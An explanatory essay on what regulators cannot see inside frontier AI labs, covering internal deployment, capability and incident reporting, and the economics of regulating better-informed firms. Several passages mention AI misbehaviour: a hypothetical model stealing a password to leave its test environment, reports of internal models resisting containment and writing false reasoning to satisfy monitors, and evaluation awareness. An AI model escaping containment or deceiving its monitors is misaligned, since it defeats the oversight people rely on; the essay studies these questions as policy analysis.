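# What regulators do not know about frontier AI labs, and whether mandatory reporting can tell them

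## What a regulator cannot see inside a frontier AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Their models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on hundreds of billions of numbers set during training rather than written by engineers. Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that skills such as solving math problems emerge in a system trained only to predict the next word, and that how such networks work is "still largely mysterious". A lab therefore can't tell from a model's design what the model can do. It has to test the model, and for a while only the lab can do so. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows relevant things that another does not. Here, the lab knows more about its model than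 the government that has to decide whether and how to regulate the lab.

As part of trying out a model, a lab runs dangerous-capability tests to find out whether the model can do some specific harmful thing, such as help make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. The lab usually sets the danger levels beforehand in a safety framework, its published statement of which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

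*Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against that level. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that requires a model to write attacks for known flaws. Staff worried that its training data had included those flaws, so they assembled 20 serious, more recently disclosed ones in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It produced working attacks on both, including one that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a single file. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

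All of this happened inside the company, on a model the public did not yet have.

### Why the best model stays in-house

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organization that developed it. Such a system is past the experimental stage and is being used for real work.

A model can stay inside a lab for weeks or months before its public release. Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skill, in early April 2026, and Axios noted in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the company had already been testing it internally. A safer version came out about two months later, in June. OpenAI was running training experiments on Astra-class models in the weeks after July 20, and the public debut followed about six weeks after that date, on September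 3, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Both figures are minimums because neither count starts on the day the model first worked.

Safety work accounts for some of the delay. OpenAI put off parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against misuse. Commercial preparation accounts for more. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, by the podcaster Patel (2026), lists misuse filters, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud partners and legal review, none of which helps a lab's own research. Having the model for internal use limits what a lab loses by waiting. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post by the head of OpenAI's coding agent, who wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before general release and that the jump in productivity had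 brought some plans forward by six months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic described Mythos as "widely used internally" late in its development, and cites Anthropic's finding that staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity.

Models used inside a lab also tend to have fewer restraints than the ones customers get. Kwon and Casper give the example of "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and note that an internal system may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs. A model can therefore pose risks before its release. Labs recognize this. In April 2026, Anthropic issued a system card, the document of test results that a lab publishes with a model. It has a section on an alignment assessment, which Anthropic made before deploying the model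 internally to check whether it pursues the aims its developers intend.

A regulator cannot see how far a lab's unreleased models are ahead of its public ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article, Mills (2026) reports what more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her in November. They said that both labs have models "far more powerful" than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Her sources are anonymous and the article contains no test scores, so it can't establish the size of the gap. The company replies she quotes address how the labs handle such models, but not how far ahead the models are.

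Two mathematical results are harder evidence that labs' internal models are ahead of their released ones. An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had stood for more than 150 years. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* recounts how an internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the most famous in mathematics. A lab can publish a proof without releasing the model that found it, but it has no similar reason to publish a working cyberattack or a recipe for a pathogen. The public evidence is therefore strongest where a regulator has least to worry about. Patel expects the gap to widen, because faster progress means more capability gained in the same number of weeks and because preparing a release takes effort away from research. This is a forecast, though the incentives he describes are real.

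### Four kinds of ignorance

What a government doesn't know about a lab includes more than one kind of thing, and the lab could not hand over all of it even if a law required it to. For example, suppose a lab called Pelham finished training a model in March. By May its engineers are using the model to write code for the next one, and Pelham has announced nothing. A state official wants to know how worried she should be.

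Pelham's files contain some of what the regulator needs. One records that the model broke into a hardened test server in seven of twenty attempts. Another is a log from April, when a copy of the model took a password and spent an hour outside its closed test environment. These are hidden facts, meaning facts about a firm or its product that the regulator cannot observe, and reporting duties suit them well. Pelham could put the seven-in-twenty result in a capability report, a statement to government of what a model can do, usually based on the lab's own tests. It could put the April escape in an incident report, a statement to government that something harmful or dangerous has happened with a model. Pelham would have to tell the truth, and the escape would have to meet the reporting threshold, the legal test that decides which events and models a lab must report.

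An official who has the seven-in-twenty figure still cannot tell from it whether two engineers got it in an afternoon or specialists spent a month trying to get the best performance out of the model. Nor can she tell whether anyone reads the alerts from the monitoring system. These are hidden actions, things a firm does or omits that a regulator cannot observe. They matter a great deal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that whether people can misuse a model depends on what safeguards its developers put in place "and how they test them" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

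A capability report can have a section on methods, and specific questions improve it. Charnock and colleagues would have labs state how long their internal models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, but the labs would still be writing the answers themselves. Anthropic's risk reports and model documentation run to hundreds of pages, and Amodei has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposes to remedy this by giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. An incident report can also expose a hidden action, but only after the fact and partly by luck. An honest account of Pelham's April escape, for example, might mention that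 nobody had read the alerts for a week. More generally, Kwon and Casper point out that incident reporting captures failures but misses the ordinary operations that came before them.

Next, the official considers a rule that would make Pelham wait 90 days before using a finished model to help build its successor. Would Pelham slow down, or would it move its computers over to an older model and carry on? If Pelham later postponed a release, would it have done so without the rule? These questions are about counterfactual conduct, which is what a firm would do under a rule it does not face, or would have done without a rule it does face. No file at Pelham holds the answers, and its managers may not have decided what they would do.

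Figures published by OpenAI show how a regulator who saw only part of a lab's computing use could overestimate the effect of a restriction. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to higher-security research environments. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the training workloads it analyzed. Use by other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that drop, so the figures imply that total use fell by only around 2%. OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily, and a report on Astra's capabilities would not have included it. The example covers one restriction that the company imposed on itself, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a law.

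A lab could tell the regulator what it intends to do, but intentions change. Anthropic once committed to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, then withdrew the commitment in February 2026 on the ground that pausing while rivals continued could leave the world less safe (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Capability and incident reports describe what happens under the current rules, so they cannot show what would happen without them.

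The last kind of ignorance concerns things that nobody knows yet, including both the official and Pelham. Pelham's engineers don't know whether their model behaves the same way when it doesn't recognize a test, or whether some prompt they haven't tried would raise its successes from seven to eighteen. Sometimes more work answers the question. In early August OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that Astra had Critical hacking ability, and it took until September 1 to reach a firm answer. Sometimes an outsider finds what the lab missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

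Other unknowns are harder to resolve. In Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what the alignment results show. Mills's sources told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version that satisfies the monitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, titled the first section of *An Alien Mind* (2026) "Intellect we don't fully understand".

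A capability report can't give a regulator information that the lab itself doesn't have. It can record the lab's uncertainty, and a government is better off hearing in August that a lab "cannot rule out" a capability than hearing nothing until September. Incident reports may be slightly more informative, since a lab sometimes learns what its model will do from an incident.

### The jurisdiction circle

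Suppose the official decides to stop guessing and order Pelham to hand over its files. She first has to show that the law covers Pelham's model. That may depend on how much computing power went into training it, what it can do, or how Pelham uses it, and the evidence on all three is in the files she is trying to get.

Kwon and Casper identify a circular problem as a basic weakness in the oversight of internal deployment. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels disclosure, checks compliance and enforces the rules. With an internal model, it can get stuck at the first step because it cannot compel the information it needs to establish jurisdiction. A regulator can also learn about a product on the market from user complaints, outside researchers, journalists and competitors, but it has none of these sources for a model used only inside the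 lab.

Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) on request. But the department can't send a request to a company if it doesn't know that the law covers it, and the bill bans non-compliant deployment only once a model leaves its developer's custody. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years in breach of the bill, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it.

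The circle is probably less of a problem for the famous labs than it sounds, because officials already know, for example, that OpenAI trains frontier models. New York also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, which should help with lesser-known companies. But a list of companies would not help the official in the example. She already knows that Pelham exists, but she has no sign of the model it finished in March. In some other industries she would have one. Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

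Much of what outsiders know about unreleased models has reached them because someone inside a lab chose to speak. A White House official said OpenAI "voluntarily" told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, and Mills's sources chose to talk to a reporter. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require labs to report certain incidents and to disclose, in differing detail, how they assess the risks of their models. It is unclear whether these duties will close the gap between what labs know and what governments know, because labs still choose what to test, what to call an incident and what to do next.

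## The economics of regulating a firm that knows more

Economists met this problem long before AI, in industries such as water supply, railroads and power transmission, where one company serves a whole market and knows its own costs better than the state does. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey explaining that year's Nobel prize in economics, cites Ronald Coase's 1945 point that a government deciding whether to subsidize such a company needs information that prices never fully reveal. Regulators mostly relied on rules of thumb. A common one let the company charge enough to earn a fixed return on its capital. Higher costs therefore meant higher permitted prices, so the company had no real motive to keep costs down. In 1979 the economists Loeb and Magat proposed a scheme that gives the company every reason to price efficiently, but only by letting it keep the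 entire gain.

### Paying for the truth

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, asked how best to regulate a monopolist that knows its production costs when the regulator knows only the range of possible costs and how likely each one is. In their model, the regulator first publishes a schedule that lists, for every cost the firm might report, the price the firm may charge and the subsidy it will receive (or the tax it will pay). The firm then reports a cost, and the regulator applies the matching line without ever finding out whether the report was true.

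The schedule has to satisfy two conditions. First, the firm must not make a loss, because it would rather shut down (the participation constraint). Second, the firm must never do better by misreporting its cost (incentive compatibility). Among the schedules that meet both conditions, the regulator picks the one with the highest expected sum of consumers' gains and the firm's profit, usually giving a dollar of profit less weight than a dollar of consumers' gains.

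The logic is easiest to see with only two possible costs, a case Armstrong and Sappington work through in *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information*. Say a unit costs either 10 or 30 to make. A firm with a cost of 10 that reports 30 gets terms on which a high-cost firm would just break even, so it earns 20 on every unit it sells. To get a truthful report, the regulator has to leave the firm at least that much profit when it reports 10. This profit is called the information rent, and the firm keeps it because the regulator must pay or concede something to learn what the firm knows. A firm whose cost is 30 earns no rent.

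The rent is 20 times the number of units a high-cost firm would sell. The regulator can therefore shrink it by setting the high-cost firm's price above its cost, so that the firm sells less. This hurts the firm's customers, but she accepts that because a smaller rent makes lying less attractive to the low-cost firm. She leaves the low-cost firm's price equal to its cost.

When costs can take any value in a range, the standard result for the price of a firm that reports cost c is

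price = c + (1 − α) × F(c) / f(c)

Here α is the weight the regulator puts on a dollar of profit, F(c) is the probability that the firm's cost is c or lower, and f(c) is the probability density at c. *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (Wei and Zou, 2025) explains the last term as the money the regulator must give every firm with a cost below c to keep it truthful when she lets a firm with cost c produce one more unit. If all costs between 10 and 30 are equally likely and α is zero, the formula becomes 2c − 10, so a firm with a cost of 10 charges 10 and a firm with a cost of 30 charges 50. If α is 1, the regulator doesn't mind who gets the money, and every firm's price equals its cost.

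The revelation principle is the theorem that a regulator looking for the best scheme need only consider those in which the firm reports its cost truthfully, even though she could also negotiate, hold an auction or send out a long questionnaire. Under any scheme, a firm's best response depends on its cost. The regulator can replace that scheme with one in which the firm reports its cost and she gives it the outcome its best response would have produced under the original. A firm that lied would get the outcome meant for a firm with a different cost, which it could have had under the original scheme by copying that firm's response, but chose not to. It therefore has no reason to lie, and the new scheme has the same outcome as the old one.

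Firms tell the truth in this theory only because the regulator pays them to and sticks to the schedule after she hears their answer. A law that merely orders a firm to state its costs includes neither the payment nor the commitment. It can still work if the regulator can check the answer and punish a lie. She can realistically do that for a lab's test logs, but much less so for its estimate of what a 90-day delay would cost it. Checking also works better when it targets the reports a firm would gain from falsifying. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* models a regulator who can pay for an audit and does so when the firm reports high costs, because the firm would gain by overstating them.

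### A safety measure that costs 10 or 30

In this example, the official wants Pelham, the invented lab with an unannounced model, to install a system that monitors what the model does inside the company. The system is worth $50 million to society. It costs Pelham $10 million if the lab's software is in good order and $30 million if it isn't, and only Pelham knows which. The official puts the probability of the lower cost at 0.6. Pelham gets no benefit from the system itself, so it will install it only if the official's payment covers the cost.

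| What the official pays | If the cost is 10 (probability 0.6) | If the cost is 30 (probability 0.4) | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Pelham installs it and keeps 20; she nets 20 | Pelham installs it and keeps nothing; she nets 20 | 20 |
| 10 | Pelham installs it and keeps nothing; she nets 40 | Pelham refuses; she nets 0 | 24 |
| The true cost, if she knew it | She nets 40 | She nets 20 | 32 |

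An offer of 30 guarantees that the system is installed, but it pays a low-cost Pelham a rent of 20. If the offer is 10, a high-cost Pelham won't install the system, even though it would have been worth 20 more than it cost. On average, the lower offer loses 8 this way and saves 12 in rent, so a rational official offers 10 and accepts a 40% chance of having no monitoring.

She could ask each lab its cost, but if she pays whatever it reports, every lab will report 30. If a lab reports 30, she could instead buy from it only with probability x. If Pelham's cost is 10, it would then expect to make 20x by lying, so she would have to pay it 10 + 20x to tell the truth. Her average gain would be 24 − 4x, which is highest when x is zero. By the revelation principle, no other interview or form would get her more than 24 on average.

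The best offer depends on the probability of a low cost and on how the official values Pelham's profit. Offering 10 is better only if the probability of a low cost is above one half. The calculation also counts every dollar Pelham keeps as a dollar lost. If the official instead valued Pelham's profit at more than a third of its face value, she should offer 30. Knowing the true cost would raise her average gain from 24 to 32, so she should pay at most 8 for an audit.

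Pelham's cost is fixed in this example. In practice a lab can usually lower its costs with effort, and an outsider who sees a low bill can't tell whether the lab worked hard or had an easy job. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added this hidden effort to the problem in 1986. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes their solution, the regulator offers several contracts. The most efficient firm picks a fixed payment and keeps every dollar it saves. Less efficient firms pick contracts that reimburse part of their costs, so they try less hard. The regulator accepts this to limit the rent that efficient firms earn.

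Laffont and Tirole's later work on quality matters more for safety. A firm on a fixed payment can also save money by doing the job badly. They found that a regulator who cares about quality should give the firm a weaker incentive to cut costs if nobody can verify quality and buyers can't judge it beforehand. If Pelham gets a flat 30 for "a monitoring system", it may install one that misses most of what it should catch.

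Firms also don't always earn this rent. According to *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988), when a firm's private knowledge is about demand and each extra unit costs more to make than the last, the regulator can get the firm to use that knowledge entirely in the public interest. If each extra unit costs less than the last, the regulator can't benefit from the firm's knowledge and sets one price regardless of demand. Armstrong and Sappington describe another case in which the regulator can do as well as if she knew everything. The firm's running costs are low when its fixed costs are high, so if it exaggerates one to be paid more, it has to understate the other and loses money there. Labs may face a mild version of this. A lab wants investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is manageable, and a single public report on the model's capabilities makes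 it harder to tell them different things.

### When the regulator cannot pay

The AI reporting laws don't pay labs for what they reveal, which is normal. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, point out that regulators often have no authority to tax or subsidize firms. They solve Baron and Myerson's problem without any payments. The regulator can then only decide which choices to permit, and the firm picks the one it likes best.

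When a regulator and a firm can't exchange payments, the regulator's best policy under certain conditions is a price cap. Firms with low costs may charge less than the cap if they prefer to. Firms with higher costs all charge exactly the cap, so the regulator can't tell them apart, and those with the highest costs may shut down. A cap would not be the best policy if payments were possible, so price caps may be popular partly because regulators have few other tools.

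Wei and Zou look at the case in between, in which the regulator can tax but not subsidize. European Union law comes close to this because it tightly restricts state aid. A ferry company serving Corsica, for example, had to repay €220 million in subsidies from France. In some markets the best policy is then to do nothing, because a tax on high prices would cut sales a lot and prices only a little. Otherwise, under fairly simple conditions, the best policy is to leave prices below some benchmark untaxed and tax higher prices at a rising rate. The regulator can't pay a firm to keep its price low, so she offers what Wei and Zou call "the weaker reward of price-setting freedom". Customers bear part of the cost, since the firm uses that freedom to charge more than it needs to.

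In Pelham's case, the official may not be able to pay, but she may be able to give an order. If she orders every lab to install the monitoring system, society gains 40 or 20 after the lab's costs, for an average of 32. She would do no better if she knew the cost, because the system is worth more than it costs either way. So where a safety measure is clearly worth its price at every lab, the information problem mostly goes away, provided that the lab stays. If Pelham expects to earn only 20 from operating where the law applies, it will leave rather than comply with an order that costs it 30.

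Not knowing a lab's costs becomes a problem for the regulator when the measure is worth having at some labs and not at others. Suppose it costs 70 at a badly organized lab instead of 30. Ordering every lab to install it now gains 40 with probability 0.6 and loses 20 with probability 0.4, an average gain of 16. Exempting labs that report a cost of 70 wouldn't help, because all of them would report it. If the regulator could pay, she would offer 10, only the low-cost lab would accept, and the average gain would be 24. If she can't pay, she needs some other reward to separate the labs, such as lighter rules or a lower fine for a lab that reports its own violation. In a March 2026 newspaper column, *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the economist Fryer describes AI regulation as this sort of problem and proposes letting companies choose between regulatory tracks.

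### The ratchet effect

A regulator deals with the same firm year after year, which gives the firm another reason to withhold information. Economists first studied this problem in Soviet planning. As Bhaskar (2014) recounts, when a factory met or beat its target, planners raised the target for later years, so its manager had less reason to try. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled the manager's choice as a trade-off between a bigger reward now and higher targets later.

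Weitzman's model takes the planner's rule for revising targets as given, but in practice planners seldom commit to one. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) lets the planner choose whatever scheme looks best after seeing the first period's output. Firms therefore produce less than they could in the first period to avoid a harder scheme in the second. The planner can sometimes still get them to reveal what they know, but may have to offer first-period terms that would be too generous if there were no second period.

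Suppose Pelham has to rebuild its monitoring system every year at the same cost, and the official makes a new offer each year. In the first year she offers 10. If Pelham accepts, she knows that its cost is 10 and will offer 10 again. If it refuses, she concludes that its cost is 30 and offers 30 the next year, which would give a low-cost Pelham a profit of 20. So a low-cost Pelham refuses. To get it to accept, she would have to offer 30 in the first year, 10 for the cost and 20 for the profit it gives up later. But a high-cost Pelham would also accept 30 and then turn down the second year's offer of 10, a move economists call "take the money and run", so she could not infer the cost from an acceptance. If Pelham values next year's money a tenth less than this year's, she can offer 28, which only a low-cost Pelham will accept. She then learns the cost, but has to pay a low-cost Pelham 18 more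 than its cost to do so.

Laffont and Tirole (1988) proved in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* that when a firm's cost can take any value within a range and the regulator can't commit to future terms, no first-period scheme gets every firm to reveal its cost. If one did, a firm could act as if its cost were very slightly higher and lose almost nothing in the first period, because small departures from the most profitable choice barely reduce profit. In the second period, it would gain extra profit in proportion to the exaggeration. The firm would therefore exaggerate its cost, and the scheme would fail to reveal it.

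A binding promise would solve this. If the regulator could commit at the start to terms for both periods, she would offer the best one-period scheme twice and ignore what she had learned. Laffont and Tirole doubt that she can, since the current administration cannot bind future ones. Some regulators try to stay ignorant, for example by reviewing a price cap only every few years. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014), in a shorter account of Tirole's work, recommends that an authority that can't draw up long-term contracts use weaker incentives and learn gradually.

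For AI labs, the ratchet would work through obligations instead of payments. If a lab shows it can finish a demanding safety test in two days, regulators might require the test the following year. A lab that reports a dangerous capability also gives the government grounds for restrictions, while a rival that missed the same capability because it tested less thoroughly has nothing to report.

Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2022), in *The Ratchet Effect*, cast some doubt on this fear. They used nine annual surveys on performance targets, from 2011 to 2019. Good performance led to higher targets, but it also went with targets that seemed easier to meet the following year, so they reject the hypothesis that success is punished. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. Targets for managers are very different from safety rules for AI labs, but the finding about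 commitment fits the theory that a lab has more to fear from candor when it can't trust the government to leave the rules alone.

### When the firms compete

The models so far assume a single firm, but several labs work at the frontier of AI. Competition helps the regulator in one respect, because it allows benchmarking, or comparing a firm with similar ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists benchmarking among the things that reduce a regulator's uncertainty. If three labs have installed a monitoring system for about 10, the regulator has good reason to doubt a fourth that reports a cost of 30.

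Callander and Li's *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (2024) shows how competition can also leave a regulator worse informed. In the model, she decides whether to allow a new technology. Several firms have products that use it, and if she allows it, the best product takes the whole market. One of these firms, the incumbent, dominates the current market. The firms know how good every product would be, while she knows only how likely each level of quality is. She wants a good product to win and suffers an extra loss if the winner's quality falls below a threshold for harm. She can't pay the firms, can't commit in advance to how she will respond, and can't check their advice, which makes it what economists call cheap talk.

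If the incumbent is the only firm, the regulator can rely fully on its advice, because it recommends the technology only when its new product would be better than its old one, which is also when she wants to allow it. When there are rivals, the incumbent recommends the technology only if the incumbent would also win the new market. She can still trust a recommendation to approve, but the incumbent doesn't tell her about good technologies that would let a rival displace it. The rivals earn nothing unless she approves, so each recommends approval whenever it would win, even with a harmful product, and their recommendations give her no information about quality.

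A cautious regulator therefore listens only to the incumbent, which speaks up for the technology less often when it has more rivals. Suppose each firm's product independently has an even chance of being better than what is on the market now. The regulator approves the technology 50% of the time with one firm, 37.5% with two, about 19% with five and about 10% with ten. As the number of firms rises from one to ten, the chance that at least one product would be an improvement rises from 50% to 99.9%.

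With enough firms, the expected winner is so good that the regulator approves by default, unless avoiding harm is nearly all she cares about. She then errs by approving some harmful products, because the incumbent's warnings no longer stop her if any rival is lobbying for approval. In the model, harm becomes very unlikely as the number of firms grows, because each firm's quality is a separate draw and the best of many draws is almost sure to be good. This assumption fits AI labs poorly, since they train similar models by similar methods and could all share the same flaw. Callander and Li acknowledge that the risk can persist when firms face a common uncertainty.

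Callander and Li's result also depends on which equilibrium they study. With three or more firms, there is another equilibrium in which every firm recommends what is best for society and the regulator ignores any lone dissenter. They set it aside because it requires firms to lobby even when they have nothing to gain from it. They may be right that firms in most industries wouldn't do this, but their pessimistic conclusion depends on that assumption.

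Callander and Li name AI as an example of a technology where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to reverse. But they exclude cases in which firms can give the regulator hard evidence, so their model has little bearing on test results and incident logs, at least if someone can verify them. It applies better to the advice labs give about proposed rules, such as a warning that a delay would cripple them or a claim that a rival's product is unsafe. Their main remedy is to give the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the new technology, long enough that it will recommend the technology even though it expects to lose it later. A government worried about the power of a few AI companies would be reluctant to grant a monopoly in exchange for advice.

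### Which assumptions fit AI labs

Baron and Myerson's regulator starts with a known prior, meaning she knows how likely each possible cost is. This information is hard to get even in ordinary industries. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that engineering models can supply a rough range of costs. It also notes that, under some assumptions, a choice between two simple contracts captures at least three quarters of the gain from the ideal scheme. A moderate error about the probability that Pelham's cost is low would also do limited harm. If the true probability were 0.4 and the official believed it was 0.6, she would offer 10 and net 16 on average, instead of offering 30 and netting 20.

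Being wrong about the 50 could be much worse. The standard models assume the regulator knows what the product is worth to the public, but the value of monitoring Pelham's model depends on how dangerous the model is, and the official has no good way to put odds on that. If the system were worth only 15, paying 30 for it would lose 15 every time. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that nobody yet knows what the right rules for AI are and that people mostly learn about a technology's harms by using it. Some theorists have stopped using prior probabilities altogether. Guo and Shmaya (2025), for example, look for a policy that does fairly well whatever the firm's costs and demand are.

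A statute commits a regulator more than an official's promise does, but a legislature can amend it, and AI changes fast enough that it probably should. Laffont and Tirole's assumption of no commitment therefore seems more realistic than Baron and Myerson's assumption of full commitment. But the firm in Laffont and Tirole's model fears that the rules will tighten, and a lab may have reason to expect the opposite. Callander argues that as the AI industry grows it will gain political power, until policymakers can no longer impose the rules they have learned they need. The argument is mostly theoretical, though Callander points to the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. If it's correct, labs have less to fear from the ratchet, but also from any penalty a regulator threatens for concealment.

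The assumption that fits AI labs worst is that a firm knows its own type, the economists' term for whatever the regulator is trying to find out. A lab probably knows roughly what a monitoring system would cost. It often doesn't know what its model can do, as with Astra's hacking ability for most of August 2026. *WSJ Opinion*, a summary of Fryer's column, lists companies that don't know their own type as an open problem for his proposal too. When a lab doesn't know its type, a payment or penalty can only give it more or less reason to find out.

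A firm's incentives can also reverse depending on whether it knows its own ability. Laffont and Tirole contrast their model, in which the agent knows how able he is, with one by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which neither side knows. Holmström's agent works hard to appear efficient, while Laffont and Tirole's may try to appear inefficient. An AI lab could plausibly have both motives. Before it has tested a model, it would like results that impress customers, but once it knows that a result would bring restrictions, it would like that result to look weaker.

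Another assumption in all these models is that a firm that turns the regulator down produces nothing and earns nothing. In the Pelham example, this meant that Pelham would never install the monitoring system without being paid or ordered to. But a lab that uses its own model to write code might well want to monitor it anyway. If Pelham had already planned to install the system, the official's 10 would buy nothing, and she would still record a net gain of 40.

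## What the firm would have done without the rule

The official in the monitoring example paid Pelham for a system that the firm might have installed anyway. To find out what difference her payment made, she would need to know Pelham's counterfactual conduct, meaning what it would have done without the payment. Regulators call an estimate of this conduct a baseline. They call a change additional if it would not have happened without the rule or the payment.

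The hardest thing for a regulator to learn about a lab is what it would have done without the rule, because no file records it. The lab also usually gains by misstating this, and it runs little risk because nobody can later prove the statement false. A lab that opposes a testing law has reason to overstate how much it already tests, so that the law seems unnecessary. If the state then offers to pay for extra testing, the same lab has reason to understate how much it would have tested anyway.

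### Three labs and a six-week rule

Suppose three labs, without a rule, would test a new model for 2, 6 and 10 weeks before releasing it. A law then requires at least 6 weeks. The first lab adds 4 weeks of testing to comply, the other two change nothing, and the three report 6, 6 and 10 weeks to the state. Every report is true, but the state would receive the same three reports in many other cases.

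| Weeks of testing without the law | Weeks reported under the law | Change due to the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 10 | 6, 6, 10 | 4 more |
| 6, 6, 10 | 6, 6, 10 | None |
| 0, 0, 10 | 6, 6, 10 | 12 more |
| 6, 9, 10 | 6, 6, 10 | 3 fewer |

In the last row, a lab that would have tested for nine weeks treats the legal minimum as good enough and stops at six. If two labs both report exactly six weeks, that suggests the law affected at least one of them, since they probably wouldn't both have picked that number on their own. It doesn't show whether the law lengthened or shortened their testing.

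It would make this worse if the state paid labs for each week of testing that the law added, because each lab would have reason to claim that it would otherwise have done none. The state would then pay for 22 weeks of testing when the law had added only 4.

Asking how long each lab tested its previous model would help the regulator estimate the baseline, but would not settle it. If the new model is more dangerous, the first lab might have extended its testing from two weeks to six without the rule. A firm that knows the regulator will use its past conduct to set the baseline can also change its conduct while the regulator is measuring it.

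### When a baseline is worth money

The best evidence on this comes from energy and climate policy, where governments and grid operators have paid firms to use or emit less than they otherwise would have.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue ran a paper mill in Maine that used about 20 megawatts (MW) of electricity, some of it from its own generators. In 2007 it joined a program in which the operator of New England's power grid paid large customers to draw less power on weekdays. The operator couldn't observe what a customer would have drawn without the payment, so its estimate started from the customer's average draw over its first five business days in the program. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), on those five days the mill turned down a generator by about 3 MW shortly before measurement began at 7 a.m. and bought the missing power from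 the grid. Its draw rose from about 16 MW to about 19 MW, then fell back at 6 p.m., when measurement stopped. The extra power cost around $10,000.

Lincoln then ran the mill as usual, drew about 16 MW and collected payment for a reduction of about 3 MW. The operator updated baselines every day but excluded days when it had accepted a customer's offer to cut power. Lincoln made an offer almost every weekday, nearly always at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The operator almost always accepted, so the inflated baseline barely moved. The payments ended in February 2008, when the minimum price more than doubled. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), electricity customers had by then paid $445,901 for reductions that never occurred. Lincoln agreed to the facts in that settlement but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It accepted a $5 million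 penalty but was bankrupt and unlikely to pay it in full.

The grid operator had accurate hourly readings of the mill's consumption, which is better data than any government is likely to have on a lab's safety testing. It still paid for reductions that did not happen, because the firm controlled the baseline they were measured against. Other firms may have done the same. The company that had enrolled Lincoln in the program wrote to its customers in January 2008 that some of them "may have increased their usage" while the operator was setting their baselines.

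Several Russian chemical plants went further and made extra pollution to earn money by destroying it. Joint Implementation, a scheme under the UN's 1997 Kyoto Protocol, gave projects a credit for each tonne of greenhouse gas they avoided, which they could sell abroad. HFC-23 and SF6 are waste gases that warm the climate more than 10,000 times as much as carbon dioxide, so destroying a tonne earned thousands of credits at little cost. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied the plants' records, and Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* summarizes their findings. Waste output rose sharply after crediting began in 2008, with no matching rise in useful output. At one plant, waste SF6 production rose from 2% to 16.9% of useful SF6 production. Schneider estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million extra credits.

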